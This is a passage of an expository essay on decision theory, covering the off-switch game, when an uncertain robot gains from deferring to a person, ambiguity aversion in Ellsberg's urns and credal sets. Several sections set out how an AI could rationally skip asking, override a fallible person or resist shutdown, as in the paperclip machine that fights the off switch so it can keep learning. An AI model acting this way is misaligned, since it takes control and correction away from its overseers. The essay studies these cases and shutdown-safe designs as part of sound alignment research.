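Suppose the person knows U and chooses rationally. She will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. On its own, the robot would act if its considered expectation E[U] was positive and otherwise switch itself off. The gain from deferring is therefore

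gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a robot assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

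Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem, since Alice's decision gives the robot free evidence about U. They add that uncertainty about the objective averages out only if the robot can't learn any more about it, and the robot can learn from a person who is able to switch it off.

However, the robot gains from waiting only if the person's decision depends on U. If she allowed the action with a fixed probability p, whatever its value, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never better than the best the robot could do alone.

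### What the error bar does to the gain

Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

gain = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. With m = 1 and s = 1, the gain is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.083. Acting alone is worth 1, and deferring is worth 1.083.

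Now suppose the robot is unsure whether its error bar is 0.2 or 1.4, and the two are equally likely. The mean of U is still 1, and the variance is still (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1. If the error bar is 0.2, U is almost certainly positive and deferring gains practically nothing. If it is 1.4, deferring gains about 0.195. The average gain is about 0.098, which is higher than before. The person would stop the robot less often, 12% of the time instead of 16%, but each stop would prevent an average loss of 0.82 instead of 0.53.

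The second layer matters here only because it changes the overall shape of the distribution of U. A robot that was certain of its error bar but whose belief about U had the same sharp peak and fat tails would gain exactly as much from deferring. The change in shape could still affect a choice. If asking the person lowered utility by 0.09, the robot unsure of its error bar should ask and the robot with the known one should not.

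Doubt about the error bar can also reduce the gain from letting someone else decide. In the running example, where B leads A by 1, an agent that let a perfectly informed person choose would gain as much as it would from finding out B's true value, which is about 0.4 with the smaller error bar and 2.7 with the larger, or 1.56 on average. With a bell curve of the same variance, it would gain 1.86. For a fixed total variance, doubt about the error bar increases the gain if all the candidate error bars are smaller than the lead, and reduces it if they are all larger. When the lead is many error bars wide, only an extreme value could reverse the ranking, and doubt makes extreme values more likely. When the error bars are already large, either option is almost equally likely to be better, so the gain depends mostly on how far apart the options typically are. For a given variance, doubt about the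 error bar makes that distance smaller.

### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should show the child a big red off switch. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler has little idea. For a robot with a bell-curve belief and a person who makes mistakes, they prove that

gain = s² × (average slope) − |m| × (probability of being overruled)

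The slope is how fast the person's probability of approving rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because her approval depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled its best guess at random.

Suppose the person judges U with a bell-curve error and allows the action if it looks positive to her. If m = 1 and the robot's error bar is 1, the robot should defer as long as the standard deviation of her error is below about 0.88. That limit rises to 3.3 if the robot's error bar is 2 and falls to 0.23 if it is 0.5. It shrinks to about a quarter each time the robot's error bar halves. A robot that is overconfident about U will therefore ignore people whose judgment is quite good.

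The robot also has reason to resolve its second-order doubt when the person is fallible. If the person never errs, a robot unsure whether its error bar is 0.2 or 1.4 has no reason to find out, because deferring is at least as good as acting alone in both cases. But if the person's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot should defer when its error bar is 1.4 and act alone when it is 0.2.

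None of this requires normal distributions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do for any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

Making a robot very unsure of what a customer wants can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that gets a noisy hint of the customer's preferences. If its designers program it to overestimate the noise, it defers more readily but makes less use of the hints, so it serves the customer worse. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports.

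### Neth's objections

Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain robot might still refuse to defer. One is that it might not value learning, because Good's theorem might not apply to it. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them, as do some agents with credal sets. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a robot that understands its own limits will give some probability to updating wrongly. Neth points out that any such probability, however small, makes it rational to refuse free evidence in some situation. There is therefore no guarantee that the robot will always accept free evidence, but if its chance of updating wrongly were one in a million, it would have to refuse evidence only when it had very little to gain from it.

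Neth's other objection is harder to dismiss. Even a robot that values learning may not be certain of learning what the person really wants. Alice might mumble, lie, or deceive herself. Suppose Rob now thinks that every value from −10 to 90 is equally likely, so that booking without asking is worth 40. With a perfectly reliable Alice, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If instead she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

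0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, where Rob was much less confident, the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%.

Good's theorem still applies, so Rob would never do worse by hearing Alice's answer and then making up his own mind. At an error rate of 2%, though, he would book the hotel whatever she said, because even after a no there is a 16% chance that she would like it, and booking is worth about 2.8 on average. Deferring means doing what Alice says, which takes away the option of booking anyway. An agent may therefore value a person's information and still not obey that person.

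Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer when Alice is likely to be wrong, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to help designers who can't write down what people want, and writing down a good prior over what people might want is presumably just as hard. Neth adapts another of Russell's examples, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and assigns some probability to their answer being misleading, it will go ahead without asking.

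### When each side knows something

So far the person has known everything relevant that the robot knew. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, somebody wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

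| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes on version 2.0, where the code is worth 2 on average, and no on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though both want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

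Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, she could decide every case herself, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

Between these extremes, a better-informed person may get fewer chances to decide. In a variant of the example, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, so she should refuse it on version 1.0 and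 accept it on 1.1. The assistant should ask less often even if she doesn't make this inference. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it defer less, although unlimited messages would let it always defer.

Garber and colleagues give a reason to object to these policies, even though the policies give the person the highest average payoff. They point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise such a function could be dangerous. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs come up in practice.

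### Learning what the person wants

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the robot learn the person's utility from her choices. In their example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot fits her answers with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives probabilities to whole curves. It then proposes a new recipe, and she can accept it or keep her usual one. Her choices are noisy because she can't reliably tell similar risottos apart.

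An uncertain robot should always defer to a person who makes no errors. If the person makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty, it should never defer. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the size of her errors and of its uncertainty, as it did for the toddler and the car. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a case where each message has a cost. A robot with no uncertainty would then never defer even to a perfectly rational person, because it would learn nothing from her answer.

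In 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 noisy comparisons and then had to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility curve never deferred, as the theory predicts. Three robots that approximated the full distribution over possible curves in different ways sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. Having roughly the right uncertainty mattered much more for deference than the method of calculating it.

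A person may be unable to rank two options. In another version of the model, she keeps both when their values are too close for her to tell apart. The payoff from deferring can then be a pair of numbers, with a small penalty for her indecision. Under a strict rule, an uncertain robot defers to her only if the lower number is at least as good as its best alternative, while a lenient rule requires this only of the higher number. If she is rational but has several conflicting utilities, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives on every one of those utilities, but it may not be better either, and the robot then has no complete ranking to act on.

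*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection to assistance games, the wider family of models where a machine tries to maximise a person's unknown utility. If some human values have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no true utility function for the machine to learn. The machine could spread its credence over millions of candidate functions and still be certain that one of them was right, so its uncertainty would not include the possibility that the person has no utility function.

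### Fully updated deference

The robot's reason to defer also weakens as it learns. With m = 1, the gain from deferring to a perfect person is 0.083 when the robot's error bar is 1, about 0.004 when it is 0.5, and about 0.000002 when it is 0.25. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that a machine already has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects to learn what it needs to know.

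*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates this with a machine that gives equal probability to three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against the first theory. The machine could guess between the other two and get half of the achievable value on average. It could also let people switch it off and pursue their own goals, which is better than guessing if it thinks they would achieve, say, 60% of what it could achieve if it knew the right theory. But by its own standard, it could get nearly 100% of that value by resisting shutdown, finding out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then making the ones they prefer.

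Russell replies that "keep observing" is also an action. Unless the machine is sure observing is harmless, it should propose that too and give people the chance to say no. He also objects that the example depends on a prior that gives no probability to anything people really want. A sensible prior would start out broad and gradually converge on their values. Even if it left out the true utility function but included one that gave people 99.9% as much value, people would probably do much better than they would without help.

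Yudkowsky answers that a machine will stop asking once more evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. It will then maximise the average over its remaining uncertainty. That uncertainty doesn't otherwise affect its choice, just as the spread doesn't affect the choice of a single bet. He believes that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would end with an average far from real human values, so the machine would treat people's objections as mistakes. If a rule did learn human values correctly, people could safely leave the machine in charge, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off.

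According to the essay, the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. If its prior is good, a refusal to shut down would usually serve people's interests, and Russell can accept it. But if its prior excludes the truth, the machine can be very uncertain and still have no doubt about what it has got wrong. Neth's objection also depended on the prior. Uncertainty about values can make an agent defer to people while it still has something to learn from them, but it doesn't protect people from possibilities the agent never considered.

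This is why some researchers look for a reason for an agent to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that people should be able to turn the agent off safely, and that the agent should neither block the switch nor try to trigger it, but should otherwise pursue its goals effectively. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between being active for a short time and a long time. Such an agent could know exactly what it wanted and still have no reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

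## Is it rational to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown?

An expected-utility maximiser cares about uncertainty over a probability only if that uncertainty changes an option's average utility or if the agent can learn something before choosing. Many people avoid unknown probabilities even when neither is true. Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about which probabilities are right, and "ambiguity aversion" to mean a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones with the same mean. They have argued since the 1960s about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake.

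### Ellsberg's urns

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls, all of them red or black, in unknown proportions. You choose an urn, name a colour and win a prize if you draw a ball of that colour. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg observed that people tend to choose the known urn whichever colour they bet on (Hill 2018, *Decision under Uncertainty*). Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red must think that the other urn has less than a 50% chance of giving red. If they also prefer it for a bet on black, they must think the same about black. The two chances have to add up to 100%, so no probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify both preferences.

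Keynes had used a similar pair of urns to discuss equal probabilities based on different amounts of evidence. An agent with a single probability function can represent this difference by giving the unknown urn a wider second-order distribution. But as Hill notes, the wider distribution doesn't change what the agent chooses, and Ellsberg's examples suggest that it should.

Ellsberg's other problem needs only one urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a version with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. There are four possible bets:

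| Bet | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ellsberg argued that a rational person might prefer "black" to "red", and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for "black" and 2/3 for "red or yellow". Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this pattern, because every bet pays either 10 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose whichever bet it thought more likely to win.

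The choices violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome in some situation, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. "Black" and "red" both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payoff to 10 for both turns them into "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". Anyone who prefers "black" to "red" should therefore also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

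### Judging options by the worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that allows Ellsberg's choices. Under their rule, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set C of probability functions, which philosophers call a credal set. It values each option at the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives:

V(option) = min over p in C of [Σ_w p(w) × u(w)]

If C contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. In the three-colour problem, suppose C contains every function that gives black a probability of 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between red and yellow. "Black" is worth 3.33 under all of them, and "red or yellow" is always worth 6.67. "Red" is worth 0 in its worst case, where there are no red balls, and "black or yellow" is worth 3.33 in its worst case, where there are no yellow balls. The agent therefore makes the choices Ellsberg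 described. No single function could reproduce them, because "red" and "black or yellow" have their worst cases under different functions.

Hill discusses the objection that the maxmin rule is far too cautious. If C includes every possible mixture of the two-colour urn, a bet on black from that urn is worth nothing to the agent, who would rather bet on black from an urn known to contain one black ball and 99 white ones. A smaller set, in which the probability of black runs from 0.4 to 0.6, avoids this result. But the agent might have a smaller set because it has more evidence or because it minds uncertainty less, and the rule does not distinguish these reasons. Ghirardato and Marinacci proved that, if two maxmin agents have the same utilities, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first agent's set contains the second's. The set therefore reflects the agent's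 tastes as well as its beliefs.

The rule also predicts an aversion that people don't always have. If the urns held ten colours instead of two, people would tend to bet on the urn whose mix is unknown. A more flexible rule values an option at α times its worst case plus (1 − α) times its best case, where α is between 0 and 1. This rule can describe people who like ambiguity as well as those who avoid it.

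### Penalising the spread directly

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, keeps second-order probabilities but stops them from averaging away. In the notation used earlier for expected utility, where qᵢ is the probability of candidate i, it is

V(option) = Σᵢ qᵢ × φ(Σ_w pᵢ(w) × u(w))

The inner sum is the option's expected utility if candidate i is correct, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent can regroup the terms, and the spread has no effect on the score, as before. If φ is a curve that flattens as it rises, good candidates add less to the score than equally bad ones subtract, so a wider spread lowers the score.

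Suppose φ is the square root and the prize is worth 1. A bet with a known 50% chance scores √0.5, or about 0.71. If an urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, a bet on red scores 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. That is the same score as a known 25% chance, since √0.25 is also 0.5. This urn has the same structure as Savage's trick penny. A narrower spread has much less effect. If the urn is equally likely to be 40% or 60% red, the agent treats the bet like a known chance of 49.5%.

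An ambiguity-averse agent doesn't penalise all second-order doubt. In the running example, option A is worth 10 and option B has a considered expectation of 11 whether its error bar is 2 or 8. B's expected utility is the same under both error bars, so it scores √11 against √10 for A, and its worst case is also 11. An agent that uses the square-root score and one that uses the worst case should therefore both choose B. Now suppose B's average is uncertain and equally likely to be 4 or 18. The mean is still 11, but B scores 0.5 × √4 + 0.5 × √18 ≈ 3.12, compared with 3.16 for A, and its worst case is 4, so both agents should choose A.

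Someone therefore has to decide which uncertainty counts as uncertainty between candidates. If each possible value of B were a separate candidate, the smooth agent would penalise all the uncertainty about B's value, including the part that comes from known chances.

Larry Epstein, another economist, objected that the smooth model makes agents mishandle lotteries whose prizes are lottery tickets. *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk* (Giraud 2014) describes the dispute. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and two others, and a preliminary draw decides whether those two are one blue and one green, both blue, or both green. If the agent thinks these three cases are equally likely, red and blue each have an overall chance of 1/3. With the square root as φ, however, a bet on red scores 0.58 and a bet on blue scores 0.46, the same score as a bet with a known 22% chance of winning.

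Somebody now tells the agent that the three cases are equally likely. Epstein argued that this only confirms what the agent already believed, so neither its beliefs nor its tastes should change. It would still prefer red, even though it now knows every probability and could work out that the two bets are equally likely to win.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied that knowing a probability is different from guessing it, even if the number is the same. An agent that knows the chances at both stages can multiply them, which leaves a single candidate that gives each colour a chance of 1/3. Giraud agrees that the model contradicts itself only if one adds Epstein's assumption. The reply works, but it means two agents with identical second-order probabilities can rightly choose differently because one was told them and the other guessed them.

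### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only when people make them one at a time. They borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone explains the decision without adding new facts. They think an ambiguity-averse agent fails this test when it has to choose in stages.

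Suppose a maxmin agent wins 10 if the ball from the three-colour urn is yellow. If it isn't, the agent is told so and then bets on either black or red. Beforehand, its best plan is to bet on red, because that plan wins on "red or yellow" and is worth 6.67. When the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, it updates each probability function in its set by Bayes' rule, and the probability of black now ranges from 1/3 to 1. A bet on black is therefore worth at least 3.33, while a bet on red may be worth nothing. The agent switches to black, so it ends up following the plan that wins on "black or yellow", which it valued beforehand at only 3.33.

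If the agent doesn't foresee the switch, it can lose money for certain. It might pay a small fee for the chance to follow its plan, change its mind, and end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when it could have had "black or yellow" for nothing. If it foresees the switch, it will want to place its bet before hearing anything, and it would pay up to 3.33, a third of the prize, not to be told whether the ball is yellow. Good's theorem rules out paying to avoid information for expected-utility maximisers, who rank their options after hearing the news just as they planned to.

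The statistician Howard Raiffa noticed a related difficulty in 1961. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, you have a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn whatever it contains, so it seems as good as the known urn. But if the coin selects red, a maxmin agent again faces a bet on red from an unknown urn and will want to back out.

An agent could avoid these problems by resolving to stick to its plan. Eran Hanany and Klibanoff worked out how it could adjust its beliefs to do so. In the three-colour example, it would discard every function that gave red a probability below 1/6 before updating the rest, and it would then have no reason to switch to black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent lets past costs affect its choices. Suppose it wins on yellow only if it has paid a fee in advance. If the fee is 3, it should pay and then bet on red if the ball isn't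 yellow. If the fee is 4, it should keep its money and bet on black. The agent therefore chooses differently in the two cases, even though the fee is in the past by then, it knows the ball isn't yellow, and it has the same two bets to choose from.

One explanation of the choices people make in Ellsberg's problem is that they apply a good habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet can often influence the odds, and somebody who won't tell you what is in an urn may have filled it to make you lose, so it makes sense to be wary of such bets. People stay wary of an experimenter's urn even though its contents can't change in response to their choice.

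### Siniscalchi's reply

Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009) that these examples illustrate a trade-off. One might want a theory of choice over time to allow any attitude to ambiguity, to make later choices depend only on what can still happen, and to have agents carry out their plans. Expected utility meets the last two requirements by giving up the first. A theory that allows every attitude to ambiguity has to give up at least part of one of the other two. Siniscalchi thinks it is partly a matter of taste which one to give up, and that critics who find the result embarrassing are also expressing a taste.

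On this view, the agent avoids learning whether the ball is yellow because a later self with different preferences would then make the decision, not because it dislikes information itself. If the agent could commit to a plan in advance, information could never make it worse off, because it could always choose a plan that ignored the information.

In a variant of the example, an agent that learns nothing about the ball has to choose between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red", and the better bet is worth 3.33. If the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to bet on "black or yellow" if it is and on "red" if it isn't. This plan is equivalent to a bet on "red or yellow", which is worth 6.67, twice as much. But the agent can't trust itself to carry out the plan, and this loss of control exactly cancels the benefit of the information, so it expects to end up with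 3.33 either way.

Siniscalchi compares the agent to a smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected that comparison, arguing that a way of handling ambiguity is a way of thinking that the agent is free to drop, rather than a fact about the body like a smoker's craving. Siniscalchi answers that the agent has already had the chance to drop it. Under the test of rationality, the agent can reconsider for as long as it likes, and if its preferences stay the same, it isn't embarrassed by them.

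This defence shows that an ambiguity-averse agent can be consistent by its own standards, but not that it does well by them, since it would give up a third of a prize to avoid learning a relevant fact. The objection is strongest for agents that face long sequences of decisions and can't commit to a plan in advance. It doesn't apply when an agent chooses once and learns nothing beforehand, as in the case Ellsberg described.

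Gilboa has defended the broader claim that rationality doesn't require an agent to have a single probability function. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys models of belief that do without one. The main argument, as Hill presents it, is that nothing anyone knows about the unknown urn supports a particular probability of black, so an agent forced to name one can't express its ignorance. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler hold that rationality includes fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and that this can matter more than consistency over time. Consistency alone is a weak standard, since an agent that was 90% sure of red for no reason could satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

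A defender of single probabilities can answer that the evidence treats the two colours alike, which is a good reason to give each a probability of one half. This answer works well for urns but less well for questions without such a symmetry, such as whether a new drug will be safe. But even if the evidence doesn't support one half, it doesn't follow that the agent should choose as if the probability were zero. Gilboa's argument supports having several probability functions better than it supports judging each option by whichever one gives it the lowest expected value. Nehring, in another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, proposes that a rational agent should aim for choices that are robust to ambiguity rather than choices that avoid it.

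### When the unknown is a value

The health ministry from earlier knows what its policies will do but not how much animal suffering matters. Gilboa's argument applies to the ministry at least as well as to someone facing an urn, because there is no record of how often moral theories have turned out to be true, and no symmetry between them that would justify giving them equal probabilities.

The suspicion that makes people wary of strangers' bets doesn't carry over so easily, because nobody sets the moral truth to make the ministry lose. Someone might still manipulate the ministry's estimate of a policy's value, such as a company that would profit from the policy. In that case the ministry should expect the estimate to be too high and lower its own expectation accordingly, which doesn't require ambiguity aversion.

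A more technical problem arises when theories measure value on different scales. Suppose the ministry is split evenly between two theories, which rate two policies as follows:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 9 | 6 |
| Second theory | 4 | 6 |
| Second theory, with 5 added to each rating | 9 | 11 |

With the original ratings, averaging favours X by 6.5 to 6, while the worst-case rule favours Y by 6 to 4. Adding 5 to both of the second theory's ratings doesn't change the gap between Y and X on that theory. Averaging still favours X, now by 9 to 8.5, but the worst-case rule switches to X because X's lowest rating is now 9, while Y's is still 6.

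An agent that averages across moral theories needs them to share a unit, which is already controversial. An agent that judges options by their worst case also needs the theories to share a zero point, so that it can compare a 4 on one theory with a 6 on another. The smooth model needs a shared zero point too, because how sharply a square root curves depends on how far a rating is from zero. Urn bets don't raise these problems, because a prize is worth the same whatever the urn contains. The argument for having no single probability therefore applies to unknown values as well, but the two formal models of ambiguity aversion apply only if moral theories are more comparable than averaging requires.

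Hill raises another difficulty for public decisions such as those on climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. If the experts report a set of probability functions whose size depends partly on how much they dislike uncertainty, what they report as fact partly reflects their own values. A panel that advised the ministry on ethics would find it even harder to separate facts from values.

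### Experiments with people

If people avoid unknown urns only because they are bad at combining probabilities, Ellsberg's choices are poor evidence about rationality. Yoram Halevy tested this explanation in a 2007 experiment with four urns, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes. One urn had known contents and one had unknown contents. A lottery with known odds decided the contents of the other two, one of which was equally likely to be all red or all black. Halevy recorded the lowest price at which each person would sell a bet on each urn, because the competing theories predict different orders for the four prices. Each theory fitted only some of the participants.

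Halevy also found that people who priced the urns filled by lottery the same as the known urn usually priced the unknown urn the same too. That fits the suspicion that ambiguity aversion is often a failure to multiply probabilities. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido found a substantially weaker link in 2015, so poor multiplication probably isn't the whole explanation.

Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices. In each round, participants divided a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. The price of a token in each account varied from round to round. Participants could protect themselves from ambiguity by buying equal numbers of tokens in the two unknown accounts. A separate group of 168 people made the same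 kind of choice knowing that each account had a 1/3 chance of paying out.

For each person and each theory, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much the budgets would have to shrink for the person's choices to fit the theory. A score of 0.9 means that the person wasted at most 10% of each budget by the theory's standards. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly. Overall, choices fitted it about as well when the chances were unknown as when they were known.

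Other theories improved more on expected utility when the chances were unknown. In that case, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with 68.2% for the broadest class of theories that allow several probability functions. One participant, who almost always bought nearly equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown chances, scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.85 for the rule that mixes the worst and best cases.

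That rule was the better description for 42.9% of people, while 44.8% were better described by a single probability function and some rule other than expected utility. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was typically just above one half. At exactly one half, the rule is identical to expected utility, so the average person was only mildly averse to ambiguity.

The way experimenters pay people can also hide ambiguity aversion. They often pay for one randomly chosen round, so someone who bets on red in one round and black in another can use that random choice like Raiffa's coin. Dembo and colleagues cite a study in which this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion. They think their own data are less vulnerable because subjects would struggle to coordinate bets across 50 different budgets shown one at a time.

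The two formal models also make a prediction that seems to be false. Both imply that an agent should be indifferent between a pair of bets with three possible prizes, devised by the economist Mark Machina. In three experiments by Chen and Schonger, reported in *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, people preferred the bet whose ambiguity affected the low prizes to the one whose ambiguity affected the high prizes.

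### Experiments with language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave a version of the two-urn problem to several small language models, including Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. One urn held 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won a sum such as $30, and drawing a black ball won nothing. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent between the urns.

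General caution doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, because the model nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value when offered a sure sum or a gamble with stated odds. Larger models are not necessarily closer to expected utility. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, up to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, on a range of questions about preferences. The more advanced models gave more human-like answers and departed further from expected utility.

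The urn experiment can't show that the small models violated the sure-thing principle, because they could bet only on red. A model that assigned a lower probability to red in the unknown urn would choose the known urn and still maximise expected utility. So would a model that rated the urns equally good and always broke the tie in favour of the known one. An experimenter would have to offer bets on black as well to rule out the first explanation, and a slightly larger prize for the unknown urn to rule out the second.

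## Should belief be a range of probabilities instead of one number?

The worst-case rule from the last section needs a set of probability functions, and so far that set has mainly been a tool for describing preferences. Many philosophers and statisticians think it is also a better description of belief. On their view, an agent with hardly any evidence about tomorrow's weather shouldn't give rain a probability of exactly 0.45. It should have a credal set, perhaps one in which the probability of rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8. (Some neural networks now output credal sets too.)

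### A set without weights

Credal sets and second-order distributions are easy to confuse because both involve many candidate probabilities, but only a second-order distribution gives each candidate a weight. Without weights, an agent with a credal set can't average the candidates into a single number.

Leaving out the weights makes sense on Levi's view that credences are neither true nor false. If no member of the set is the correct one, the agent can't be unsure which one is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have an opinion on every question. The agent counts one event as more likely than another only if the whole committee agrees. Given new evidence, the agent updates each probability function in the set separately by Bayes' rule.

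Averaging probability functions can also lose a judgment they share. Suppose one function gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. The probability that both events happen is 1/9 under the first function and 4/9 under the second, which averages to 5/18. But the averaged function gives each event a probability of 1/2, so the probability of both would be 1/4 if they were independent. Averaging has made each event evidence for the other. That is the right result for a die of unknown loading, because rolling a two is evidence that the die is loaded towards twos. It is harder to defend when the two functions represent the beliefs of experts who agree that the events are unrelated.

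### The case for a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on such people, and the case has no obvious symmetry, so it is hard to defend 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next thing will be toothpaste. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence itself is too limited. Elga uses the example to explain the appeal of credal sets, though he ends up rejecting them.

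Levi thought that a precise probability in such a case would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important reason for beliefs to be imprecise. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. A credal set can represent a difference in weight. It can contain only the value 0.5 for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a wide range of values for a coin that nobody has tossed.

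A range also allows an agent to refuse both sides of a bet. If an agent with a single probability values one side at e, it values the other at −e, so it must find at least one side acceptable.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that a precise agent can't suspend judgment by spreading its credence evenly when a quantity can be described in more than one way. Suppose all you know is that a car took between one and two hours to travel 100 kilometres. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, there is a 50% chance that the trip took less than an hour and a half, which means an average speed above 67 km/h. If you spread it evenly over the possible speeds instead, the chance is 67%. No single distribution is even over both, but a credal set that contains every distribution treats time and speed alike.

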